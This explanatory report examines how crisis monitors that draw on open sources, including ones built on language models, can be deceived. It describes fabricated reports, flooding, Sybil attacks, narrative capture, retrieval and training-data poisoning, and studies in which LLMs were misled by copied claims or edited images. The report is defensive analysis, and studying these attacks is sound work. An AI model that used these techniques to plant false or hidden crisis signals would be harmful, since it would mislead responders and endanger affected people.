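# Deceiving AI systems that detect crises from public information: cases and defences

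## How AI infers a crisis from public reports, and where it can be deceived

A crisis monitor is an automated or partly human system that uses incoming reports to infer whether and where a crisis is happening, such as a war, an earthquake, a riot or a disease outbreak. Crisis monitors rely largely on open sources, which anyone may lawfully obtain. These include news, social media posts, public maps, crowdsourced reports and public sensor readings. Volunteers have read through reports themselves for online crisis maps, but software now does much of this work. A growing share of that software contains a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

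Anyone can publish to many of the open sources that crisis monitors use. Someone who wants a monitor to report an attack that never happened, or to miss one that did, may therefore only need to publish something where the monitor will collect it, without breaking into its computers.

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Commission developed Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), one of the largest working crisis monitors. This web platform gathers news, social media and official notices to help public health staff watch for disease. More than 110 countries use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*, the text of WHO's October 2025 announcement of a new version with added AI. EIOS is a convenient example because several of its users have published how they work with it.

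### From report to alert

A monitor typically collects reports, extracts an event with its place and time from each one, removes duplicates, weighs what is left, and raises an alert if the evidence is strong enough.

Collection starts with a choice of sources, and more sources are not obviously better. In July 2023 Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, ran two EIOS source lists side by side for two weeks. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual list of 56 sources produced 1,138 articles and caught 15 of the 20 health threats that the team reported in that time. A list of over 1,000 sources caught 16, about half a day sooner, but produced 35,546 articles, about 31 times as many. The usual list also had a weakness, since only 35 of its 56 sources turned out to be active.

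Extraction turns the text of a report into a structured record. EIOS tags texts with more than 600 categories and matches place names to a geographical database, according to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*. Language models extract information well when an article is simple. In *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025), a study of news about attacks in Colombia, a GPT model identified the location correctly in 98.6% of the cases that the researchers checked by hand and misidentified the armed group in 3.5%. The model struggled with articles that covered several attacks, and the researchers excluded them.

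Duplicates come from both databases and the press. GDELT, a large public database that codes the world's news into events, creates several rows for a single event, one for each pair of actors and each event code. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) warns that a plain count of rows therefore badly overstates the coverage. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of these copies have innocent origins in agency stories, shared ownership or syndicated columns.

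Weighing reports is the least developed step. In *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026) observe that many automated pipelines treat every post as equally plausible once they have sorted it into a category. In their design, a language model compares each post with independent estimates of shaking and damage from the US Geological Survey, then gives it a plausibility score from 1 to 5 and a confidence level for that score. They tested this on more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes. They checked whether the scores varied and whether the resulting reports changed, but not whether the scores were correct.

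People usually still make the final decision. At South Korea's disease control agency, eight trained staff screened EIOS for five months in 2023. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they screened 99,945 items, of which 2,844 looked like possible threats and 425 remained after verification. To verify an item, the staff compared sources and, where needed, wrote to embassies and official contacts in other countries. They caught eight events an average of 20 days before WHO posted them.

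How often such systems are deceived is mostly unknown. The German team listed freedom from hoaxes among twelve qualities worth measuring, but judged the data hard to collect and instead measured seven others that its officers had ranked higher. The Joint Research Centre's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS)* (2022) described the platform's misinformation detection as experimental and based on style and tone. Style is a weak test now that language models can write a fluent news item in seconds.

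### What a language model adds

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. Training sets the model's internal numbers using a very large body of text. Retrieval is a separate step in which an AI system searches an archive or the web and adds what it finds to the model's input. A monitor built on a language model therefore draws on both what the model learned in training, months earlier, and the results of a recent search.

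Neither of these checks the content against real events. Staff of the human rights group WITNESS make this point with examples in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. They generated a fake security-camera image of Times Square, and both ChatGPT and Gemini identified it as genuine and named the landmarks. They also edited a photograph of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, which had burned down in July 2025, to show the building intact and added an October 2025 date stamp. Gemini cited the shadows as support for the false time, and mentioned the fire only when asked directly about the building's present state. The tests date from around the end of 2025, and newer models may well do better.

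### Where an adversary can enter

A *fabricated signal* is a report, image, reading or account that someone has made to look like evidence of an event that did not happen. The system takes it in at collection, and if the forger is careful, extraction then turns it into a record with a place and a time. On 19 June 2021 the website MarineTraffic, which plots ships from radio position messages that volunteers receive and upload, showed two NATO warships leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams in Odesa showed both ships still in port. Innes, Dawson and Innes, writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, point to a simple explanation, which is that anyone in the world could submit position data to the site and the site did not verify it. They note that press accounts looked instead for sophisticated interference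 with satellite navigation.

*Flooding* means publishing so much material that genuine reports are outnumbered, buried or left unchecked. It also enters at collection, but does its damage later, when someone has to assess the material. The Korean team faced about 650 items a day and picked out 19. An adversary who added several thousand plausible items could bury the genuine reports even if no reader believed the added ones.

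In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many separate participants to outvote or outweigh the real ones. The attack targets the weighing step and gets past duplicate removal because each false participant can word its report differently. The same miscount can arise without false accounts. In *Evidence Poisoning*, the open-source investigator Nico Dekens describes how a weak claim on social media becomes an article on a low-quality site, which other sites rewrite. Translators drop the hedges, and an AI tool condenses all the versions into a clean paragraph. An analyst then counts five sources, although they all derive from the same one.

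*Narrative capture* is control over how events are described across many sources, so that a system adopts one party's account even where the individual facts are true. Checking the facts one by one will therefore not catch it. It affects both how the system extracts events from text and how it weighs the evidence. Whether the system records an "invasion" or an "exercise", and which side it records as the attacker, depends on the words that most of the articles use.

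*Data poisoning* comes in two kinds. *Training-data poisoning* plants material for a model to learn from. It happens before the monitor receives any reports and can distort both extraction and weighing. *Retrieval poisoning* plants material for a search to find, so it enters at collection and again whenever the system looks for confirmation. This material has no effect unless a search returns it, so it helps to know the *exposure*, the share of runs in which it reaches the model's input. Exposure is easiest to achieve in a *data void*, a topic with so little reliable material that a search returns whatever exists. Mass publication intended to shape what language models learn or retrieve is called *LLM grooming*. Researchers have tested both kinds of poisoning, on AI forecasters and on models in training.

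### False alarms and missed alarms

A *false alarm* is a report of a crisis that is not happening, and a *missed alarm* is a failure to report one that is. A government looking for a pretext, a trader who has bet on a falling market, or a prankster gains from a false alarm. The false tracks off Crimea would have suited anyone who wanted NATO to look like the aggressor. An army that hopes to surprise its enemy, or officials with an outbreak or a massacre to hide, would prefer a missed alarm.

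Defences against faked crises tend to make real ones easier to hide, and vice versa. For example, a monitor that requires more confirmation before it raises an alert is harder to trigger with a forgery but easier to keep silent. An adversary can exploit this by staging false alarms until the operators raise the threshold or stop paying attention, and then attacking. A low false-alarm rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can withstand manipulation.

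### Why independence matters

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic of weighing. In its odds form, with H for "the event is real" and E for the evidence, it reads:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Given the evidence, the odds that the event is real equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is real than if it is not.

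Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a crisis in some town today is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and that a report of a crisis is five times as likely if there is one as if there isn't. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 5 five times, or by 3,125 in total, which raises the probability to about 97%. If the five reports are copies of one report, which may look much the same on screen, they multiply the odds by 5 only once, and the probability is about 5%.

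Real reports are often partly dependent on one another. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard result for sources whose errors follow a bell curve with equal spread and a correlation of ρ. Together, k such sources are worth k/[1+(k−1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five sources are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never raises the total above 2.

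*Corroboration*, support for a claim from several reports, counts in full only if the reports are independent, and their text alone cannot establish that. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves this. Suppose two reports agree on a claim that started at even odds, and each comes from a source that is right 80% of the time. The claim is 80% likely to be true if the second report is a copy of the first, and 94% likely if it is independent. A rule that receives only the reports' content has the same input in both cases, so it must give the wrong probability in at least one. It lacks *provenance*, the record of where a report came from and how it reached the system.

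Copies of a false report can make a language model more likely to accept its claims. Metales and colleagues showed several models short news reports containing false claims about invented people, so the models had no other information to check them against. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports under different outlets' names. For phi4, a larger open model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that could be due to chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. Adding a note that all the copies came from one wire story reduced Gemini's acceptance to zero. The note also reduced its acceptance of true claims to zero, so it seems to have worked as a general warning rather than making the model count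 sources.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result, that most of the models tested strongly discounted exact repetitions. Shao and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol which source each report came from and asked them to count each source once. Where reports from the same source had independent errors, both models followed the instruction in all 744 test cases, but their answers got worse because they discarded good evidence. Recent models can evidently follow a rule about provenance, but someone has to supply the provenance, and an adversary has good reason to falsify it.

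One defence is to find copied reports and show the model only one version of each. Metales and colleagues' text-matching software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints. At that rate, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten copies, which then passes for a new source. It caught none of the copies that a language model had reworded. A second test, which flags a report if it adds few new names or figures to an earlier one, did much better. The researchers ran both tests on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for reworded ones, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. When the rewriter also invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the lies. The method does not work against sources that agree on a lie and write it up separately, because there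 are no copies to find.

### The limit that possible fabrication sets

Suppose the reports look independent, but when no event has happened, an adversary fabricates the whole set with probability q. Then P(E | not H), the probability of seeing the evidence E without an event, is at least q. Since P(E | H) cannot be more than 1, the evidence can multiply the odds of an event by at most 1/q.

If q is 2%, the reports can multiply the odds of a crisis by at most 50. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, that gives 50 to 99, or a probability of about 34%. In the case most favourable to the monitor, a real crisis always produces all five reports. If each report also appears by honest mistake one time in five, the five reports that previously gave a 97% probability of a crisis now give 33%, and a million more would add less than one percentage point. For the probability to exceed 50%, q must be below about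 1%; for it to reach 95%, q must be below roughly one in 1,900. If a real crisis would produce such a set of reports only half the time, the maximum multiplier also halves.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes made essentially this argument about telepathy in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*. A Mrs Stewart was said to have guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, where chance predicts about 7,420. If luck and telepathy are the only explanations considered, telepathy is almost certain. Jaynes added ways the report could be wrong, such as clerical error, a hidden mirror or fraud, and judged each more likely than telepathy to begin with. More spectacular data then strengthen the case for deception. To convince a sceptic, one has to lower the probability of deception below that of the claim, which is the 1% threshold in the crisis example.

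Reports that all agree can mislead even when nobody is lying. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models police line-ups in which a small fraction are biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and guilt starts at even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If one in ten thousand is biased, ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence than three, because witnesses in unbiased line-ups sometimes disagree and so perfect agreement suggests bias. Genuine accounts of an explosion also differ, so a monitor has some reason to distrust a stream of reports that all match.

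The absence of reports is similarly limited as evidence against a crisis. If an adversary has probability m of suppressing or burying every report of a real crisis, then receiving no reports can lower the odds of a crisis by at most a factor of 1/m. With m at 10%, a monitor that starts from even odds and receives no reports should still put the probability of a crisis at no less than about 9%.

Evidence that the adversary would probably fail to fake can raise these limits. More posts cannot, because whoever forged the first five would have forged the sixth as well. Suppose the monitor also checks a sensor that the same adversary could falsify only one time in twenty. The probability that both the posts and the reading are forged is then 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. The evidence can now multiply the odds by at most 1,000 instead of 50, which raises the limit on the probability from 34% to 91%. The Odesa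 webcams were evidence of this sort, as are an embassy's reply to the Korean agency and the earthquake data that Douglas and colleagues give their model. Gathering such evidence takes staff time or causes delay, and for many crises it hardly exists. No network of instruments detects massacres, for example. The one-in-twenty figure will not stay fixed either, because an adversary who learns which reading is decisive has good reason to target it.

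## Volunteer crisis maps: Kenya, Haiti, Chile and Libya

In the first hours of many crises, the only evidence comes from people nearby. Ushahidi is free software for collecting and mapping their reports. The volunteers who ran its early maps had to decide quickly which strangers to believe, and they did nearly all the checking by hand.

### Kenya and Haiti

Violence spread in Kenya after the disputed election of December 2007. The government banned live news coverage, and much of the press censored itself. Ory Okolloh, a Kenyan blogger, asked readers to send in what they saw or heard, and soon had more replies than one person could handle. On 3 January 2008 Okolloh proposed a website to map the reports, and volunteers launched it about a week later. As Okolloh recounts in *Ushahidi, or ‘testimony’*, staff read every report before it went online. Where possible they phoned or emailed the sender,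 and they compared anonymous reports with press coverage. If a report seemed credible but they could not confirm it, they published it with a note that it was unconfirmed.

Someone posted a false report of violence in the north-eastern town of Garissa. Within hours, several other people had written in to say there was none. Okolloh thought that with enough reports a truth emerges and the false ones matter less. That requires people on the spot who are able and willing to write in. Few did when Ushahidi mapped the war in eastern Congo later in 2008, so a false report from a town there could easily have gone unanswered. Okolloh's explanations for the low response include power cuts, the price of phone credit and fear of reprisals.

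On 12 January 2010 an earthquake in Haiti killed more than 230,000 people. A small team based at the Fletcher School, near Boston, started an Ushahidi map within hours, working from news reports, Twitter and Facebook. Soon anyone in Haiti could also text a free number, 4636. Volunteers, mostly Haitians at home or abroad, translated, sorted and located 80,000 of these texts, each typically within five minutes. Only a small share of the texts reached the Ushahidi map, over 2,000 according to Columbia Journalism Review and about 3,000 by another count.

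Jaroslav Valuch, who managed the map, described its checks to the magazine. For a text message, the team often called the number back and tried to speak to the sender. For a tweet, they looked at whether trusted accounts had repeated it, whether its location data placed the author in Haiti, and whether people in Haiti followed the account. The last check is useful because someone who lives in Port-au-Prince probably has followers there already, and an impostor would have struggled to gain them quickly.

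The team also mapped unverified reports and looked for clusters. A tweet, a text and a news item about a collapsed building on the same street were stronger evidence than a single tweet. This method works only to the extent that the reports are independent, and Valuch acknowledged that retweets complicated it.

Most of the errors researchers have measured in Haiti came from how the messages were handled. In one comparison of the original texts with the volunteers' categories, half the texts were judged to be in a category that missed their main point. An independent review put the error rate at 36%. *Characterising Locality Descriptions in Crowdsourced Crisis Information* found that many place descriptions were vague or ambiguous. None of these findings shows how many senders were lying.

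Accounts also differ on how useful the map was. The United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* reports that responders used it to decide where to send help, though the report's two authors were students at the school that ran the map. The coordinator of the text service objects, in *The first full report about Mission 4636*, that earlier reports credited international organisations with work that Haitians had mostly done, and done faster and more accurately. *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project* (Morrow, Mock and colleagues, 2011) examined the first two weeks. Patrick Meier, who started the map, calls its findings mixed on his blog, iRevolutions.

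### The false call for help in Santiago

After an earthquake struck Chile in February 2010, volunteers opened another Ushahidi map. It received a message in English from someone who claimed to be under rubble at home, at Lautaro 1712 in the Estación Central district of Santiago, with a phone that did not work. A few hours later, a second plea arrived through Twitter, giving the same street number and district. Its writer claimed to be trapped with a child and without supplies.

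Ford (2011) reports in *Can Ushahidi Rely on Crowdsourced Verifications?* that police went to the address twice and found that the couple who lived there were well and that the earthquake had not damaged the area. An investigation a few days later established that both reports were false and that the Twitter user had been impersonating a *Dallas Morning News* journalist.

The hoax was crude, but it got past two of the checks that had worked in Haiti. Nobody could call back a person whose phone was broken, and the second message looked like corroboration because it arrived by a different channel and named the same place. Ford does not say whether the same person sent both messages. Even if two people did, the second message would not have confirmed the story, because anyone who had seen the first could have written it.

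Two other checks would probably have worked. A search for the supposed journalist might have led to the newspaper, which could have confirmed whether the account was genuine. A neighbour, or anyone with a list of damaged districts, could have said that the building was standing. But both checks take time, which a person under rubble may not have. With only those two messages to go on, the police were arguably right to send a car the first time. The second trip is harder to defend, unless the first team had failed to find the right house or report what it saw.

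### Libya: a map that the combatants could read

After Haiti, a group of crisis mappers formed the Standby Task Force, a network of volunteers trained in advance. On 1 March 2011 it began mapping the uprising in Libya against Muammar Gaddafi. OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, had requested the map, and this was the first time it had activated the Task Force, according to iRevolutions (2011). The Task Force started with 166 trained volunteers, according to Meier's *Crisis Mapping Libya*, and by its own count had mapped over 450 reports by 8 March.

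UN Volunteers, the UN's volunteering agency, describes how the work passed through several teams. One team searched the press and social media, another found coordinates, and a third reviewed each report and passed "critical" ones to a verification team. The most experienced checkers therefore did not have to read everything.

The larger change was that Libya's government had good reason to look for the people sending reports, and could read any public map, whereas nobody had been hunting the people who sent texts in Haiti. The Libya map was therefore password-protected at first. *Security Concerns for Libya Crisis Map* (2011), by the Standby Task Force and UN OCHA, set out a plan for opening it using two sites. Vetted users saw everything on one, while the public site showed only each report's title and location, without the text or the link to its source. Aid operations that OCHA had listed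 appeared at a rough central point for the town instead of their real address.

The planners also worried about how reports came in. They accepted no text messages, and told people inside Libya to write from a secure email account and keep names out of the subject line, which would become the report's public title. The team wrote in its welcome note, half joking, that it needed to make sure new volunteers weren't Gaddafi, and it required them to answer questions about their background.

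These precautions protected honest witnesses but made their reports harder to check. Without phone numbers, nobody could call the witnesses back. Readers of the public map could still object that an event had not happened, as people had done about Garissa, but now only vetted users could see who had reported it and follow the link to judge for themselves.

The war also gave people a new motive to post reports. Tactical military information began appearing on the map as a no-fly zone approached, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Did Libyan crisis mapping create usable military intelligence?* (2013). *Crisis Mapping Intelligence Information During the Libyan Civil War* (Stottlemyre and Stottlemyre, 2012) traces an example from outside the official map. Website operators phoned a source in Tripoli, then tweeted in English that 200 to 250 cars with mounted guns were waiting at a tobacco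 factory, and a user who made maps picked up the tweet. A NATO official said at the time that the alliance drew on Twitter and other open sources, but there is no public record of how far commanders relied on crisis maps.

A fabricated report can do far more damage than the Santiago hoax did if an air force might act on the map. A rebel could exaggerate the size of a column of vehicles to attract an air strike. A government agent could report a nonexistent column to draw aircraft away, or to get them to bomb a factory full of workers. The Task Force could vet its volunteers, but it could not vet sources whom other people had spoken to by phone.

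UN staff disagreed about whether the Libya map had been worth the effort. In its *Libya Crisis Map Deployment Report*, the Standby Task Force says the OCHA staff closest to the project valued it, while others at the UN thought nobody had yet demonstrated a use for live maps. The Task Force cautioned that its own review was not independent.

### Checking the source and checking the content

In *Verifying Crowdsourced Social Media Reports for Live Crisis Mapping*, Meier describes the procedure the Task Force was developing, which starts with the source. The checker reads the account's profile and searches for the name elsewhere. A new account with few posts is suspect, and a long record can show bias, exaggeration or past accuracy. The checker then looks at who follows the account and who repeats its posts. Posting times suggest the person's time zone, which can show that a supposed witness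 is on another continent. If doubts remain, the team asks its own contacts if they know the person.

The checker then examines the content, looking for reports of the same event from unconnected people. If the account is repeating someone else's claim, the checker tries to find out who made it first and whether the time of that first post makes sense. For photographs and video, the Task Force borrowed methods from the BBC, whose journalists checked buildings, signs and cars against the claimed location, shadows against the claimed time of day, and the visible weather against weather records. They also listened for accents and slang that did not fit the claimed location.

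Meier's rule of thumb is to do both, though he accepts that a trusted source may sometimes be enough, and that identifying each witness matters less when there are many independent ones. The *Verification Handbook*, a free guide for journalists and aid workers that Craig Silverman edited in 2014, teaches a similar routine, which is to find the original item and then establish who made it, when and where.

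Map teams differed over how much confirmation was enough. In its verification guide, Ushahidi accepts two text messages from different phone numbers, or a text that confirms a report from another channel, but tells teams to check that one person has not texted a report and then tweeted it. It also warns about "poisoned data", such as false reports of violence at a polling station meant to keep voters away. U-Shahid, which used Ushahidi's software to monitor Egypt's 2010 parliamentary election, required at least one known source. This stopped someone with two phones from verifying their own report by texting from two unknown numbers, which the general guide's test would allow. It also meant that when two honest strangers reported the same ballot-stuffing, U-Shahid could not verify it until it reached a known witness or obtained clear pictures.

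Military intelligence has long rated the source and the information separately. The Admiralty code, which NATO forces use, gives the source a letter and the information a number. The letters run from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, with F for a source that nobody can yet judge. The numbers run from 1 for information that other sources confirm to 5 for improbable, with 6 for information whose truth cannot be judged. The first Santiago message would have been rated F6. A normally accurate account that suddenly announces something very unlikely might be rated A5, which warns the reader that someone else may have taken over the account. Ushahidi's software offered only "verified" and "unverified", so its users could not record that a reliable source had reported something improbable.

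### What map teams actually did

Ushahidi employed Heather Ford as an ethnographer to study how teams verified reports. Every report appeared as "unverified" until someone changed the label, so readers could not tell whether the team had not yet checked a report or had checked it and found it false. After the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, officials working with the local map wanted the label removed. Ford explains in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Verification of crowd-sourced information* (2013) that they could not promise to check reports, and the word "unverified" implied that somebody was doing so. The original Kenyan team, which had worked amid deliberate rumours, considered the same feature essential.

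Many teams consisted of citizens who had never worked together and whom aid agencies did not know, so their approval of a report did little to convince the people who had to act on it. Ford suggested showing readers the context of each report so that they could judge it themselves. That is good advice when the public is in no danger, but the Libya map team had to hide that context.

Ford also considered letting the public vote on whether a report was true, but saw that partisans could rig the vote in a political dispute. Ranking senders by their past accuracy seemed little better, because many people in a disaster are reporting for the first time. Most Ushahidi maps were small, and many depended on telephoning volunteers or staff around the country. How well a team could check reports depended largely on its local contacts. The study was based on interviews, so it describes what teams did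 but does not measure how often they were right.

### Whether unverified reports are worth having

Meier accepts that no set of checks guarantees the truth, but defends collecting doubtful reports anyway. He argues that false information can lead to deaths, but so can a lack of information, and that a correct report is useless if it arrives too late. He cites public health experts who would rather investigate a rumour of an outbreak than wait for certainty.

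His best comparison is with emergency telephone lines. In *Calling 911*, a post on iRevolutions, he notes that Americans make about 240 million emergency calls a year and that the operator cannot immediately verify any of them. Some callers are pranksters, and others are criminals who report a fake emergency to send the police elsewhere. False calls have cost lives, yet no government has abolished the service. Police fine or jail offenders instead. Prank calls reportedly fell in Ohio after an advertisement told callers that the police knew where they were.

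The argument is easier to assess as a calculation. Suppose that responding to a report costs C whether or not it is true, and that responding to a true one brings a benefit B, measured in the same units. If p is the probability that the report is true, a response is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{B}$$

Suppose a rescue is worth fifty times the cost of a trip. The police should then go whenever a report has more than a 2% chance of being true. With 10 true reports in every 100, they should answer them all. An adversary would have to add more than 400 false reports to each 100 to bring the share of true ones below 2%, and the police would probably run out of cars long before that.

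By the same reasoning, an air strike requires much stronger evidence, because acting on a false report kills people who would otherwise have been safe. A map entry that is good enough for sending an ambulance can therefore be far too weak to justify bombing. Meier similarly writes that organisations differ in how much uncertainty they can tolerate, but a public map's makers cannot choose which organisations use it.

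Libya also shows a weakness in the telephone comparison. Police can deter false callers because they can often trace the phone and punish its owner. Meier suggested that aid groups could work with phone companies to warn subscribers that they risked prosecution for deliberate false reports. But in a civil war, one of the armed parties may control the phone company and could trace witnesses as well as liars. For this reason the Libya map did not accept text messages, giving up the deterrent to protect the people whose reports it most needed.

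Poynter (2014) reported that Syria Tracker, a volunteer map of casualties in the Syrian war, had published only about 5,000 of the more than 80,000 reports it had received. The team considered about a dozen of its more than 600 contributors credible. Lara Setrakian, founder of the news site Syria Deeply, doubted that someone who hated President Bashar al-Assad would report without bias, and took casualty figures only from an organisation with its own network of reporters. She thought crowdsourced maps were better suited to less political facts, such as the price of bread.

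Setrakian's objection applies even when no report is a hoax. Witnesses on one side of a war may share the same rumours and the same enemy, so ten of them can be sincere, unconnected and wrong in the same direction. Calling them back will not reveal the error. But Syria Tracker's stricter policy left out 75,000 reports. Not all of them were false, and some may have been the only record of a death. Its dozen trusted sources could also disappear. The founder, Taha Kass-Hout, said that some reporters sent material for months and then stopped, and that the team rarely learned why. When a monitor relies on so few people and they are arrested, the drop in reports may be mistaken for a drop in violence.

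### Which checks generative AI has weakened

Most of the checks on these maps worked because a convincing fake took effort, though it was still possible to make one. In 2011 journalists around the world reported the abduction of Amina Abdallah Arraf, a gay blogger in Damascus whom a 40-year-old American man had invented. He had to write the blog himself, but a language model can now write believable histories for hundreds of such people, in the local slang and with posts at the right hours. A long posting history is therefore much weaker evidence that a person is real than it used to be. The need for old accounts is still some obstacle, although an adversary can create accounts well in advance or buy old ones.

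Different wording is now much weaker evidence that reports come from different people. Reworded copies got past the text-matching software that Metales and colleagues tested, and a volunteer skimming texts would do little better. The Haitian team's check on followers is also less reliable, because the followers may be fake too. It remains useful if the checker already knows some of them.

Pictures have become less reliable. WITNESS's edited photograph of the burned-out shopping centre in Kut, for example, could have satisfied a checker who compared the buildings and the light with the claimed location and hour. Only someone who knew of the fire would have had reason to doubt it. A phone call also proves less than it did in 2010, because software can now hold a conversation in a synthetic voice.

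Generative AI has had much less effect on checks that depend on someone being at the scene. During the violence in southern Kyrgyzstan in 2010, about 2,000 people joined a Skype chat in which members added only people they knew and could vouch for. When a rumour spread of an attack across the border, one member phoned a contact in the army unit guarding the crossing and learned within minutes that nothing was happening. When texts claimed that humanitarian aid was poisoned, one member learned from a contact at a phone company that the senders were not where the poisoning had supposedly occurred, and another went to check in person.

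A forger using a language model would still have to deceive the border guard, the phone company and the person standing beside the aid. But such a network depends on existing friendships, so outsiders can't build one in the hour after an earthquake. It also helps little in places its members have fled.

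## Automated monitors: conflict event data and earthquake alerts from phones

Three systems now in use cover far more ground than volunteers, who could telephone a witness but could not read the whole world's news. The Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT) uses software to process news reports, while the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) employs trained researchers. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts infers earthquakes from the motion sensors in people's phones rather than from written reports.

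### GDELT: software codes the news

GDELT collects news from around the world, translates it into English from 65 other languages and extracts the events. It has published the results every 15 minutes since 2015, according to the GDELT Project's *GDELT 2.0*. Each record shows who did what to whom. ONS, Britain's statistics office, explains that the software gives the action a code from CAMEO, a standard list of political events. It adds the number of articles that mentioned the event in the first 15 minutes, and a score from −10 to +10 for how much that type of event tends to destabilise or stabilise a country. The score depends only on the code, so a protest by 10 people gets the same score as one by 10,000. GDELT does not check whether the event happened.

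To handle duplicates, GDELT tries to match each new article to an event already on file. A separate table lists every article that mentioned the event and when it appeared, so a user can look for the outlet that published the story first. GDELT Project's *Querying, Analyzing and Downloading* describes a cruder rule in an older version of the data, which kept one record per day for each combination of two actors and an event code. A hundred articles about one clash then counted once, which is a decent defence against flooding, but all the protests in Russia on a given day were also recorded as one. GDELT stopped updating that version in February 2014.

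### How a count of articles became a count of kidnappings

On 14 April 2014 the armed group Boko Haram abducted 276 girls from a school in Chibok, in north-eastern Nigeria. The data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight then used GDELT to argue that kidnapping in Nigeria was rising fast. It reported 2,285 kidnappings in the first four months of the year, 151 of them on the day of the Chibok abduction. The GDELT Project's *FiveThirtyEight Explores Nigerian Kidnapping Trends Using GDELT* (2014) called the first of FiveThirtyEight's two posts a "great timeline analysis".

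Erin Simpson, a social scientist who had worked closely with GDELT's users, pointed out on Twitter that the figures counted news stories. OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data* explains what went wrong, and Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) reprints the site's own account. The number of news reports available to GDELT had grown enormously since the early 1980s, so a chart of kidnapping reports would have risen even if kidnapping had not. GDELT had also failed to merge many accounts of the same crime because they conflicted. Over the first week, reports from Chibok put the number of kidnapped girls at more than 100, then 200, 130 and 234. Honest witnesses often disagree, and here their disagreement probably inflated the count.

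The site's map was also misleading, because GDELT put a kidnapping at the centre of Nigeria when the article named no place. This made Kaduna state, which is there, look like one of the worst places in the country for kidnapping.

Analysts usually correct for growing news coverage by dividing the number of reports on a subject by the total number of reports. FiveThirtyEight tried this with GDELT's worldwide total. OpenNews objected that the result reflected the international press far more than kidnapping in Nigeria. When reporters around the world cover one abduction, its share of the news rises along with the number of reports.

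An adversary could also hide a real escalation from a monitor that tracks the share of articles reporting attacks by publishing articles on other subjects. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 articles about a province report attacks, or 5%. Another 1,000 articles about its football clubs would cut the share to 2.5% without suppressing any genuine reports. A monitor that tracks the raw count instead would be easier to set off with fabricated articles.

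As in the Nigeria case, a widely read claim about protests rested on such counts. In *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, Hoffmann traces a 2020 *Economist* headline that protests had become more widespread and frequent to a think tank's analysis of GDELT data. The claim may well be true, but it needs evidence that protests had grown, not just the coverage of them.

Judging by how GDELT works, a forger could add a false event with one article in any outlet it monitors. Many of these are small local outlets, which GDELT sought out to improve its coverage beyond the West. To simulate a surge, the forger would need more articles, preferably with differing details so that the software does not merge them.

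### ACLED: researchers code the news

ACLED also works mainly from other people's reports. Its founder, Clionadh Raleigh, says in Trumanitarian's *Data Deification* that it publishes more than 375,000 events a year and typically employs about 250 people. Staff go through a fixed list of sources each week: news media, reports by institutions and aid groups, local partner organisations, and social media accounts that ACLED has vetted. They do not collect social media in bulk.

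ACLED's *Sourcing* (2023) argues that adding sources can make the data worse, because they may repeat the biases of the existing ones on a larger scale. The German trial of EIOS source lists supports this. But ACLED cannot keep its list fixed, because outlets close and new ones open. When it adds a source, it also tries to code that source's past reports, because the new source would otherwise produce an artificial spike similar to the one in the Nigerian chart. Coding years of old reports takes a lot of staff time.

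ACLED's codebook defines a violent event as a single altercation at a named place on a particular day. If a source reports fighting on five days, ACLED's researchers record five events. If an air strike happens during a ground battle, they record only the battle. When a report mentions 1,000 deaths "across the country", they look for the separate incidents behind it, whereas GDELT would put a single point in the middle of the country.

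ACLED has each week's data reviewed three times, by the original researcher, a manager who compares it with the rest of the region, and a final reviewer. The researchers correct event records later if better information appears. ACLED justifies this work by arguing that software often cannot tell whether two articles describe the same event.

ACLED's *How is information collected?* (2023) says that its researchers do not independently verify events, although its local partners often do. One source is enough for an entry. When an armed group makes a large or unusual claim, the researchers look for confirmation elsewhere, because other sources would probably have noticed such an event.

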